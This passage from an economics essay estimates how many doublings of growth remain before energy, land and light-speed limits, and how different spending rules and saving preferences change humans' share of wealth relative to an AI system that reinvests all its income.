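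Sandberg also sees a need for early rules, though he doubts that speed itself would waste much. He cites an argument that using resources too early could reduce what could eventually be achieved with them by a factor of 10^30. Assadi warns that an evolutionary future may be impossible to stop, or that trying to stop it may create serious risks.

### Which assumptions Shulman rejects

Shulman accepts much of Hanson's model, including colonists with different aims, stars that go to whoever arrives first, and nobody to enforce property titles.

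Shulman mainly rejects Hanson's assumption that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is in front. Hanson's results apply far from where colonisation began, after any group with a lasting advantage in speed has had time to pull ahead. Shulman expects colonists to run out of reachable galaxies before the Locusts' tiny advantage could put them in front.

He also rejects the assumption, built into Hanson's equation for U, that an oasis is valuable only for the seeds it sends out. The Eudaimonians plan to enjoy their oases after the race, so they can stop once they fall too far behind to win more stars, whereas Hanson's colonists keep chasing the front.

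Hanson allows that fast-expanding values could arise by mutation as well as be present from the start. The error correction Shulman expects would stop Eudaimonian probes from turning into Locusts, but it would not remove any Locusts present from the start.

How long selection has to work depends partly on how far a probe can fly in one trip. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in a single voyage. With hops of 100 light years, as in the earlier example, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes 1,000 generations, and faster colonies can gain ground in each one. Sandberg points out that his earlier plan with Stuart Armstrong involves far fewer generations, because probes fly directly to every reachable galaxy and then spread to the stars inside it.

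Unlike the Eudaimonians, the colonists in that example who spent half of what they built on comfort did not wait. They would be about 2,000 light years behind when the leaders finished crossing the galaxy.

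## How many doublings are left

Humans who consume half their income keep about 79% of the world's wealth if the economy stops growing after five doublings, and about 1% if it stops after twenty. To forecast their share, we need to estimate how many doublings remain before saturation. Energy is the easiest thing to count, because every factory, computer and robot needs it and physicists know how much the Sun supplies.

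### Counting in energy

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy puts world energy use at 18 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). Growth of about 2% a year since then would bring it to roughly 20 TW. Starting from 18 TW instead would change the number of doublings left by only 0.15.

At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to every square metre that faces it. Earth blocks a disc of about 1.275 × 10^14 square metres, so it receives about 173,000 TW. It reflects 29% of this and absorbs the rest. To get the Sun's whole output, we multiply the same 1,360 watts by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun. The number of doublings to each limit is then

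log₂(limit in TW ÷ 20)

| Limit | Power (TW) | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,230 | 61 | 5.9 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 8,700 | 13.1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 44.1 |

Murphy gives the same limits in years. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, it would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,300. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so these limits are about 13 and 43 doublings away.

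Waste heat comes first in the table because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy estimates Earth's average surface temperature, in kelvin, as

T = ((S(1 − α) + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

where S is the 1,360 watts of sunlight, α is the fraction reflected, p is the heat people add per square metre of Earth's disc, and σ is a constant that links a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. The 33 is a rough allowance for greenhouse gases. At today's energy use, the formula gives 15°C. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would add about 0.6 degrees, and after 13.7 doublings the average surface would reach the boiling point of water.

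That calculation is for energy from sources such as nuclear fusion, which add heat Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. But panels that absorbed all the sunlight reaching Earth, including the 29% it now reflects, would still raise the average temperature to about 38°C by the same formula. Thirteen doublings is therefore an upper limit for an economy on Earth, and an economy that kept the planet comfortable would have to stop earlier or move its industry into space.

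Forecasts of when growth will reach these limits have changed much more than the limits themselves. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that heat from human energy use would rival the Sun's within two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. Murphy, who assumes slower growth, estimates about four hundred years. He also notes that energy growth has been weakening for 50 years.

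### The human share at the limits

If wealth grows in proportion to energy use, the multiples in the table can serve as F, the growth factor of the whole economy, in the total-growth equation. The humans' share, starting from 99%, is then:

| Consumed fraction (c) | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 0.04% | about 2 parts in a trillion |

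The c = 0.5 row is the easiest to check by hand. At Earth's limit, the square root of the saver's growth factor is about 883. The humans' wealth is 0.99 times that, or 874, which is about 10% of the total of 8,670.

Even humans with a tiny share of wealth could be very rich. Those who consumed half their income would be about 44 million times richer when growth reached the Sun's limit than they are today, and those who consumed nine tenths would be about 34 times richer.

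The table keeps the share formula's assumptions of equal returns, a constant c, secure property and no wages. It also assumes that all growth comes from reinvestment and that nobody has divided up the remaining resources in advance. If an auction assigned all of the Sun's future output when the economy reached Earth's limit, humans with a c of 0.1 would get about 97% of it instead of 77%.

### Why energy is an imperfect measure

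The economy can grow faster than its energy use. World output has grown by about 3% a year, which Murphy splits into 2% from using more energy and 1% from producing more with each unit of energy. An earlier post, *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), divides that 1% into efficiency gains and everything else, including finance, property and other services that use little energy.

If output kept growing one and a half times as fast as energy use, the 13 energy doublings before Earth's limit would allow almost 20 doublings of the economy, and the 44 before the Sun's limit would allow 66. Humans with a c of 0.5 would then have about 1% of wealth at Earth's limit, rather than 10%.

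Efficiency cannot keep improving at that pace everywhere. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, so even a perfect motor would add less than a third of a doubling. LEDs are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs but can improve only threefold before reaching the theoretical limit for white light. Magnus Vinding adds in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the best solar panels already convert over 40% of the light they receive, so they could improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

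Murphy expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. Even a tenfold gain would add only 3.3 doublings. It would lower the humans' share at Earth's limit from 10% to about 3% at c = 0.5, but by less than one percentage point at c = 0.1.

Computing may have much more room to improve. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who found a gap of forty orders of magnitude, or about 133 doublings, between existing computers and an ideal one-kilogram machine. Lloyd's limit is for performance per kilogram, so we can't use it to work out how much more computing each watt could provide, and real machines are unlikely to come close to it. Still, the gap makes the ceilings on motors and lamps a poor guide to an economy made up mostly of computers.

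### Better goods without more energy

Services and better designs might keep adding value even if energy use stopped growing and efficiency stopped improving. Murphy doubts this could last long. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and total output still rises tenfold every century. Those resources would make up 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would be almost free, so one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price.

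Murphy thinks the price of necessities would stop falling before then. In his example of a more realistic path, activities that need few resources grow from half of the economy to three quarters and then stay at that share. Total output would double only once during that shift.

In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, Hanson agrees that growth must end but rejects this argument. He uses a standard formula for the satisfaction, U, that people get from energy, E, and everything else, N:

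U = E^a × N^(1 − a)

At competitive prices, people spend a fraction a of their income on energy, however large N becomes. If a is 0.1 and N doubles ten times while E stays fixed, U doubles nine times. Satisfaction can grow without limit even though energy never becomes nearly free, because it keeps taking a tenth of income.

Hanson expects growth to end because returns diminish on everything, including better designs. If virtual-reality designs improved by 4% a year, they would become a billion times better every 529 years. To value the later design that highly, a user would have to be indifferent between keeping today's design and taking a gamble with a one in two billion chance of getting the later one and otherwise getting one half as good as today's. Hanson thinks humans are nowhere near that sensitive to subtle differences in design.

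The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed on Econlib (2009). He argued that economics is about value rather than matter, and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not continue forever in simulations. He did not see why a shortage of atoms would be a problem, since a simulated world would not need to be accurate at the microscopic level.

In a reply that Caplan quotes in a later post on Econlib, Hanson calculates that an economy doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. With about 10^10 people alive today, that is equivalent to 10^140 people per atom at today's standard of living.

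Slower growth runs into the same problem a little later. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky assumes 2% annual growth and calculates that after 8,200 years the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. That is several of today's world economies for each atom in the galaxy. He estimates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years.

Humans with a c of 0.1 would own about 0.0002% of all wealth after 250 doublings, the same share as with a c of 0.5 at the Sun's limit. Only a c of about 0.01 would leave them with most of it, about 94%. But most of the galaxy's matter is too far away for anyone to reach that soon.

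Some readers told Karnofsky that creativity could keep improving life without more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a year made up entirely of such seconds, and a person living that year on every atom in the galaxy. The economy would be about 3 × 10^77 times as large as today's, which takes around 9,000 years at 2% growth. (Karnofsky gives 3 × 10^78 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this only changes the date by just over a century.)

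After another 1,200 years of 2% growth, each of those years would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable, but he thinks anyone who knew how to arrange matter to produce so much value would do it quickly and reach the limit, instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years.

Even if better goods add doublings, they may not reduce the humans' share as much as new factories would. Suppose a software update makes every existing machine twice as productive. Both owners' wealth doubles, and their shares stay the same. If owners have to build new machines to get the improvement, the AI system benefits more because it reinvests more. The tables treat all growth as requiring new investment, so they overstate erosion to the extent that existing assets improve without it.

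### The stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of physical growth through which the economy might reach these limits once AI can do most mental work.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Sensors and phones would let an AI system watch each worker and give real-time advice, and it could plan the work of whole factories. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. People who had lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Forethought estimates that these effects together would increase physical output about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings.

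These doublings might reduce humans' share by less than the total-growth equation predicts, because much of the increase would come from better organisation and extra workers rather than reinvestment, and humans would still earn wages. The estimate is also rough, because a factory with twice as many workers needs more machines and materials, and the comparison between firms assumes that AI could bring most of them close to the productivity of the best.

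In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can make more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make those parts, and eventually more factories, without any single robot having to copy itself. Growth would no longer depend on the number of human workers, so it could continue until energy, land or materials ran short.

Forethought thinks energy would be the limit on Earth. It assumes robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or about 10^16 watts, and each would need 100 watts, like a human body. Earth could then support 10^14 robots. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist, so their number could double about 30 times. The economy would double far fewer times, because it starts with billions of human workers.

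A better comparison is with the world's 8 billion people. There would be 12,500 robots for each person, so the labour force could double more than 13 times, while energy use would double only nine times, from 20 TW to 10,000 TW. The counts differ because the world now uses about 2,500 watts per person, 25 times as much as one of these robots. If output depended mainly on the number of workers, measuring growth by energy use would undercount it by more than four doublings. However, Forethought's calculation leaves out the energy that factories, vehicles and buildings would use.

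The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of structures close to physical limits. Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, so Forethought expects this stage mainly to speed up growth. Forethought does not estimate how much it would add to Earth's final capacity. Tiny machines might help robots reach the efficiency of a human body, but they could not increase the amount of sunlight Earth receives.

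### The case for an earlier stop

Vinding doubts that most of this growth will happen. Economists mostly forecast slower growth, research is yielding less for the same effort, and progress in chips and supercomputers has slowed. World output has doubled three times since 1965, but its growth rate has fallen from around 6% a year to about 3%. He argues that growth may already have peaked. In support, he also wrote that the computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not seem to have kept growing after 2018, but it has grown enormously since then.

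Slow growth can still produce many doublings. At 1% a year, the economy would double about 43 times in 3,000 years. Vinding's evidence about falling growth rates is therefore more relevant to when the economy will reach its limits than to how large it can become. His argument about efficiency ceilings does bear on its final size.

Murphy expects growth to stop much earlier. He thinks energy use will probably peak and then decline, possibly within decades, because fossil fuels made most of its past growth possible and their use cannot keep rising. At 2.3% a year, 30 more years of growth would add just one doubling.

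Land could also run out before energy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output per square kilometre of built-up land stayed the same, total output could double only about six times before all the habitable land was built up. Taller buildings, better use of space or construction on the sea would allow more doublings.

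They find room for about ten more doublings in energy use on Earth, compared with the 13 estimated above. They assume that people use 40 TW and that only 44,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth. The second figure appears to be four times too low, because they multiply the average sunlight per square meter over the whole globe by the area of Earth's disc, which is only a quarter of the globe's surface area.

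The table gives the humans' share if growth stops at several earlier points.

| Where growth stops | Economy doublings | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After about 30 more years of energy growth | 1 | 99% | 98% | 74% |
| After the gain from AI-directed workers | 3.3 | 99% | 91% | 19% |
| When habitable land is full, or waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 6 | 98% | 69% | 4% |
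| When people and robots use 5% of Earth's sunlight | 9 | 98% | 35% | 0.6% |

An early end to growth most helps humans who consume half (c = 0.5), because their share falls fastest between about six and thirteen doublings. Those who consume a tenth lose little in any of these cases, while those who consume nine tenths lose their majority unless growth stops almost immediately.

Growth could also stop before any single resource ran out. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on the assumption that returns to capital are exactly constant. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital. If α is exactly 1, doubling capital doubles output. If α is even slightly lower, each new unit of capital adds a little less than the last, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

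For example, suppose machines at first produce twice what it takes to replace them as they wear out, and their owners reinvest everything. Growth ends when output per machine has halved, which takes 1/(1 − α) doublings of the number of machines. That is 10 doublings at an α of 0.9, 20 at 0.95, and 100 at 0.99. A small error in α could therefore change the forecast as much as the choice between the sunlight reaching Earth and the Sun's whole output as the energy limit.

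Technology could offset the falling returns. Drawing on past research into US productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. In their model, growth speeds up whenever

α + 0.32 > 1

so α only has to exceed 0.68. An α of 0.9 would then be no obstacle, as long as research kept paying off at that rate. This is hard to guarantee, particularly near physical limits, where there are fewer improvements left to find.

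Governments could choose to stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider limits on large AI training runs, bans on using AI for certain work, and copyright rules that restrict training data. They think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the economic and military rewards would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, but people smuggled out both.

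A rule that only delayed growth would leave the number of doublings unchanged. To preserve the humans' share, governments would need a lasting limit on the size of the economy, such as a ceiling on waste heat. The limit would stop growth after six doublings only if it also kept owners from moving their factories into space.

### What would narrow the range

Better data on heavily automated industries would help show how soon returns fall, for example whether a robot factory that doubles its machines on the same land nearly doubles its output. Forethought also lacks reliable data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows, though this would help us estimate the speed of growth more than its limit. Knowing how much computing a watt can provide in practice would be more useful for estimating the number of doublings, since computers could keep adding value after motors and lamps had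 reached their limits.

Going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output takes 31 doublings, but these matter much less if resources beyond Earth have owners before industry spreads through the solar system.

If industry spreads first, small differences in how much humans consume greatly change their share of wealth. By the time the economy used the Sun's whole output, humans who consumed 5% of their income would still hold about 95% of all wealth. Those who consumed 10% would hold 77%, and those who consumed 20% would hold 8%.

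## Whether faster growth means less erosion

Those shares would be the same whether the economy took forty years or a thousand to reach the Sun's whole output. The humans in that calculation always consume the same fraction of their income, so faster growth raises their spending as quickly as their income. Real owners may behave differently. If the return on wealth jumped from 3% to 30% a year, some people would go on living much as before and reinvest the difference. They would then lose much less of their share than they would under slow growth.

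### Three spending rules

Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth, the AI system starts with 1, and both earn 3% a year. Humans receive 2.97 units of income in the first year and consume 0.99. That is a third of their income and also 1% of their wealth, so they could be following any of these rules:

- Income rule: consume a third of income every year.
- Wealth rule: consume 1% of wealth every year.
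- Fixed-amount rule: consume 0.99 units every year, however rich they become.

The share formula, odds = 99 × 2^(−cn), assumes the income rule, so only c and the number of saver doublings, n, matter.

For the wealth rule, let m be the fraction of wealth that humans consume each year. Their wealth grows at r − m and the AI system's grows at r, so after t years

odds = 99 × e^(−mt)

The return cancels out again, but the formula now contains years instead of doublings. If m is 1%, the odds fall by about 1% a year however fast the economy grows. At a return of 3%, the saver's wealth takes about 1,017 years to double 44 times, and by then the humans' share has fallen from 99% to about 0.4%. If the saver's wealth doubled every year, 44 doublings would take 44 years, and the humans' share would still be about 98.5%.

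For the fixed-amount rule, let x be the amount consumed each year. This has the same effect as the one-time division into two pots described earlier. The consumption pot must hold x/r, which earns exactly x a year, so the odds settle at

odds = 99 − x/r

The loss is therefore x/r of the humans' starting wealth, which is 33 units at a return of 3% and only 3.3 at 30%.

The table shows the humans' share after 44 saver doublings.

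| Return on wealth | Income rule | Wealth rule | Fixed-amount rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| 10% a year | 0.4% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 30% a year | 0.4% | 97.3% | 98.97% |
| Doubling every year | 0.4% | 98.5% | 98.99% |

A higher return makes more difference when humans consume a larger fixed amount. At a 3% return, if they consumed 2.9 units a year, nearly all of their starting income, they would end up with 70% of all wealth. At a 30% return, the same spending would leave them with 98.9%.

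People who own galaxies will probably spend more than people do today, so it is more realistic to assume that spending rises at a fixed rate. If spending starts at x a year and rises by g a year, it costs x/(r − g) of starting wealth, where r is the annual return. Suppose humans start by spending 0.99 units a year and spend 2% more each year. At a return of 3%, this would cost 99 units, which is all their wealth. At 30%, it would cost about 3.5 units.

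Growth might also keep accelerating. Forethought estimates that fully automated factories would at first double the number of robots in about a year. The growth rate would then double after every one to five doublings, until each doubling took days or weeks. If the saver's wealth grew in the same way and no doubling took less than a week, 44 doublings would take roughly 3 to 10 years. Humans could consume 10% of their wealth in each of those years and still end up with at least 97%.

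Under the wealth rule, the spender's share also erodes in the years before such a boom. At an m of 1%, fifty years of ordinary growth would lower the odds from 99 to about 60, whereas ten years of explosive growth would lower them only to about 90.

### What saving theory predicts

Economists usually derive people's saving from their preferences. The standard model describes these preferences with two numbers: ρ, a person's time preference, and θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as they consume more. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from another dollar of it if θ is 1, and cuts that value to a quarter if θ is 2.

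Suppose this person consumes C₀ this year and C₁ next year. An extra dollar is worth C₀^(−θ) to them now. If they invest it, they have 1 + r dollars next year, and they discount the value of each by a factor of 1 + ρ. They will keep moving money between the two years until neither use is better:

C₀^(−θ) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × C₁^(−θ)

Rearranging gives

(C₁/C₀)^θ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ)

and if the rates are small, consumption grows at about

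(r − ρ)/θ

a year. Someone who lives entirely off their wealth and always earns the same return will consume a constant fraction of that wealth, so their wealth grows at this rate too. (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* uses the same relation in reverse, to find the interest rate that goes with a given rate of growth.)

For example, if r is 10%, ρ is 2% and θ is 2, wealth grows by 4% a year. The owner consumes 6% of their wealth each year, which is 60% of their income.

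If two owners have the same θ, the gap between their growth rates does not depend on the return. Suppose θ is 2 for both, but one has a ρ of 0 and the other a ρ of 2%. At a return of 10% their wealth grows by 5% and 4% a year, and at 30% by 15% and 14%. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, so the less patient owner's wealth shrinks relative to the other's at about the same rate each year. Wealth doubles sooner when growth is fast, so the less patient owner falls behind by less in each doubling.

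If the two owners differ in θ, the gap between their growth rates widens as the return rises. Suppose both have a ρ of 2%, but θ is 1 for one and 2 for the other. Their wealth grows by 8% and 4% a year at a return of 10%, and by 28% and 14% at a return of 30%. High returns favour the owner with the lower θ, who can even overtake a more patient rival.

The AI system in the main example grows at the full rate r because it consumes nothing. For humans who follow the theory, the consumed fraction of income is

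c = 1 − 1/θ + ρ/(θr)

Only the last term depends on the return, and it shrinks towards zero as growth gets faster. If θ is 1, the other terms cancel and humans consume a fraction ρ of their wealth each year, which is the wealth rule. If θ is 2, they always consume at least half their income, so at high returns they almost follow the income rule. Faster growth therefore reduces the erosion from impatience, but not the erosion from a θ above 1.

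The next table gives the humans' share after 10 saver doublings if ρ is 1%.

| Return on wealth | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 91% | 49% | 31% |
| 30% a year | 98.7% | 73% | 47% |
| Doubling every year | 98.9% | 75% | 49% |

Once growth reaches 30% a year, it matters far more whether θ is 1 or 2 than whether growth gets any faster.

If θ is below 1, a high return can make c negative, which means humans would always rather postpone consumption. With a θ of 0.5 and a ρ of 1%, this happens at any return above 2%. They would then reinvest everything, as the AI system does, and their share would not fall.

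This formula does not produce a fixed level of consumption below a person's income, because someone with a constant θ always wants to consume more as they get richer. A fixed level would make sense for someone who gains nothing from consuming beyond a certain point.

### Whether growth could exceed 30% a year

For humans whose behaviour is close to the wealth rule or the fixed-amount rule, the return on wealth over the coming decades matters a great deal. Forecasts usually cover output growth rather than returns, but in an economy that runs on capital, sustained output growth would require similarly high returns. Researchers often define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy would double about every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

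Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, bases part of the case for explosive growth on history. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve that fits the record since 10,000 BCE reaches infinite output by 2047. Output cannot become infinite, and the early figures are less reliable than recent ones, but the record makes it hard to treat today's growth rate as a permanent ceiling.

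Davidson attributes the acceleration to a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% a year. AI systems that could do human work, including research, might restore the loop, since extra output would pay for more AI systems.

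In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey did not mention AI or the longer historical record, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation is also plausible.

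Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments does not need any new ideas, only a rapidly growing number of AI workers. In their model, growth passes 30% a year once the cost of an AI system that can replace one worker falls below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of its output that the whole economy saves. They estimated the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, the economy would have to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have managed in the past.

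The spender's consumption can therefore affect how fast the economy grows. If humans own 99% of wealth and consume nine tenths of their income, the economy saves about 11%, and the cost of an AI worker must fall to about $6,300 before growth becomes explosive. If they consume half, the cost only has to fall to about $56,000.

Samuel Hammond argues against explosive growth in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. He questions whether returns to capital can stay constant, and he cites a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep growth steady. AI could supply the extra researchers, but Hammond expects each addition to help less. He also doubts that rapid progress in one industry would carry over to the rest. A pizzeria can keep getting better at making pizza until people tire of it and want hamburgers,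 and the new ideas about pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers.

Hammond also argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The saver does this, but it also buys machines, which it wants for their own sake or for later use. Profits would be at risk mainly in factories built to supply humans with more than they wanted to buy.

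He expects AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. He thinks productivity grows by a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage, so every doubling takes longer than the last. If output rose each year by 2% of its present level, the first three doublings would take 50, 100 and 200 years. Humans who consumed 1% of their wealth a year would see their share fall to about 75% over those 350 years, even though the economy had grown only eightfold.

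Recent growth has been ordinary. In July, the International Monetary Fund forecast that world output would grow by 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Australian Industry Group, 2026). Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that the United States economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September. Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% in the same quarter, so the AI boom is clear from what firms buy, but it has not made the whole economy grow unusually fast.

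### Feedback within AI research

Faster AI research could come before faster growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether better AI models speed up the making of still better ones enough for progress to accelerate on its own, without more human researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard) divided by the growth of research effort
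- the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. The first is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, which means that a one-point improvement in a model must make research more than about 15% more productive.

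Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, and ln(4)/16 is about 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to keep rising as models take over more of the work.

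The comparison is sensitive to the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which one estimate listed in the paper puts at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. If engineers had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4%, below both thresholds. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

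Even if progress is fast at first, it could slow later. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that may reach only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues add that research could run short of computing power for experiments or good training data. On the other side, they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

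AI research could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but it takes longer to find out whether a new medicine or building method works. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in tasks that are easy to check. If returns on most wealth stayed near 3%, humans following the wealth rule would keep losing share at the same rate per doubling, however quickly AI models improved.

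### Saving before the growth begins

People may change how much they save as soon as they expect explosive growth. Someone who will be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when transformative AI arrives. If households expect nothing else to change, they consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down its capital. This result assumes a θ of 1. According to the paper, saving could rise instead if θ were smaller.

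Households behave very differently when they compete for control of AI labour. On the day AI arrives, the model gives each household AI labour in proportion to

(household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, and when it is 1, a household with twice as much wealth gets twice as much. With λ at 1, households begin by saving about 80% of output. One-year interest rates start at about 10% or 16%, compared with about 3% when λ is 0, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe. The author, Caleb Maresca, calls the saving rates extreme and expects people to save less in reality.

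The households in the model are identical, but the two owners in the main example differ, and a λ above 1 would give the wealthier owner a share of AI labour even larger than its share of wealth. Suppose λ is 2 and each owner counts as one household. Humans with 99% of wealth would get 99.99% of the AI labour, but if their share of wealth had already fallen to 27%, they would get only 12%.

The extra savings from this race would pay for data centres and other equipment, which could bring transformative AI sooner and make everyone richer earlier. This is the main objection to the model's conclusion that the race leaves everyone worse off. The model excludes this effect because it fixes both the chance that AI will arrive in each year and the total amount of AI labour. Maresca accepts that private research spending probably affects the arrival date, and suggests that later work could let investment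 create more AI labour. If saving does bring explosive growth forward, humans who follow the wealth rule gain both from consuming less beforehand and from spending fewer years in a slow economy.

There is no sign yet of households rushing to save. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* reports that American households have been saving less and drawing on their savings. They might expect to be richer, but they might also have needed the money, since petrol was above $4 a gallon and wages had at times lagged behind prices. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to AI.

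### Telling the rules apart

A few years of high returns would distinguish the rules. For example, an investor with $10 million might earn 3% a year and spend $100,000, and then see the return rise to 30% for ten years.

| Rule | Spending just after the rise | Spending after ten years | Wealth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of income | $1 million | $7.4 million | $74 million |
| 1% of wealth | $100,000 | $1.8 million | $182 million |
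| Fixed amount | $100,000 | $100,000 | $194 million |

Founders and early investors in fast-growing companies have had returns like these, so researchers could use records of their wealth and spending to see which rule best describes their spending. They would need to count the rise in value of unsold shares as income.

Such people may be thriftier than most, since those who spent their money early would not have become so rich. A better test would follow people whose wealth grew quickly for reasons unrelated to their own saving, such as heirs to shares in a company that later boomed. It would also need to run long enough to show whether they kept raising their spending or found that they had enough.

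## How the speed of light slows compounding

The three spending rules assume that wealth keeps doubling as long as owners reinvest enough. An economy that had put the whole solar system to use could keep doubling only by expanding to other stars, and nothing can reach them faster than light.

### From exponential to cubic growth

Suppose owners leave the Sun in every direction at speed v. After t years, they can have reached everything within a distance of vt. If each cubic light year holds the same amount of matter, ρ, the resources within reach are

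R = (4π/3) × ρ × (vt)³

Ten times as many years therefore give a thousand times as much. The growth rate is the yearly increase in R divided by R, and everything except t cancels out:

growth rate = 3/t

Faster probes make the sphere larger but don't change its percentage growth rate. R doubles when t rises by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2, so each doubling takes about a quarter as long as the time that has already passed.

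| Years since departure | Growth per year | Years until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

Between year 100 and year 10,000, the volume of the sphere reachable at the speed of light doubles about 20 times. An economy that kept growing at 3% a year would double about 420 times.

The sphere limits growth, but a slow economy takes a while to reach that limit. Sandberg uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year for nearby space. At that density, an economy that had filled our solar system and grew by 3% a year could go on compounding for almost 500 years before it ran out of systems within reach. By then it would be using about 2 million stars, 21 doublings more than the Sun alone. Over those doublings, the share of all wealth held by humans who consume a tenth of their income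 would fall from 77% to about 42%. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit immediately, because the nearest star is more than four light years away. Very fast growth therefore leaves fewer doublings in which reinvestment can change shares of wealth.

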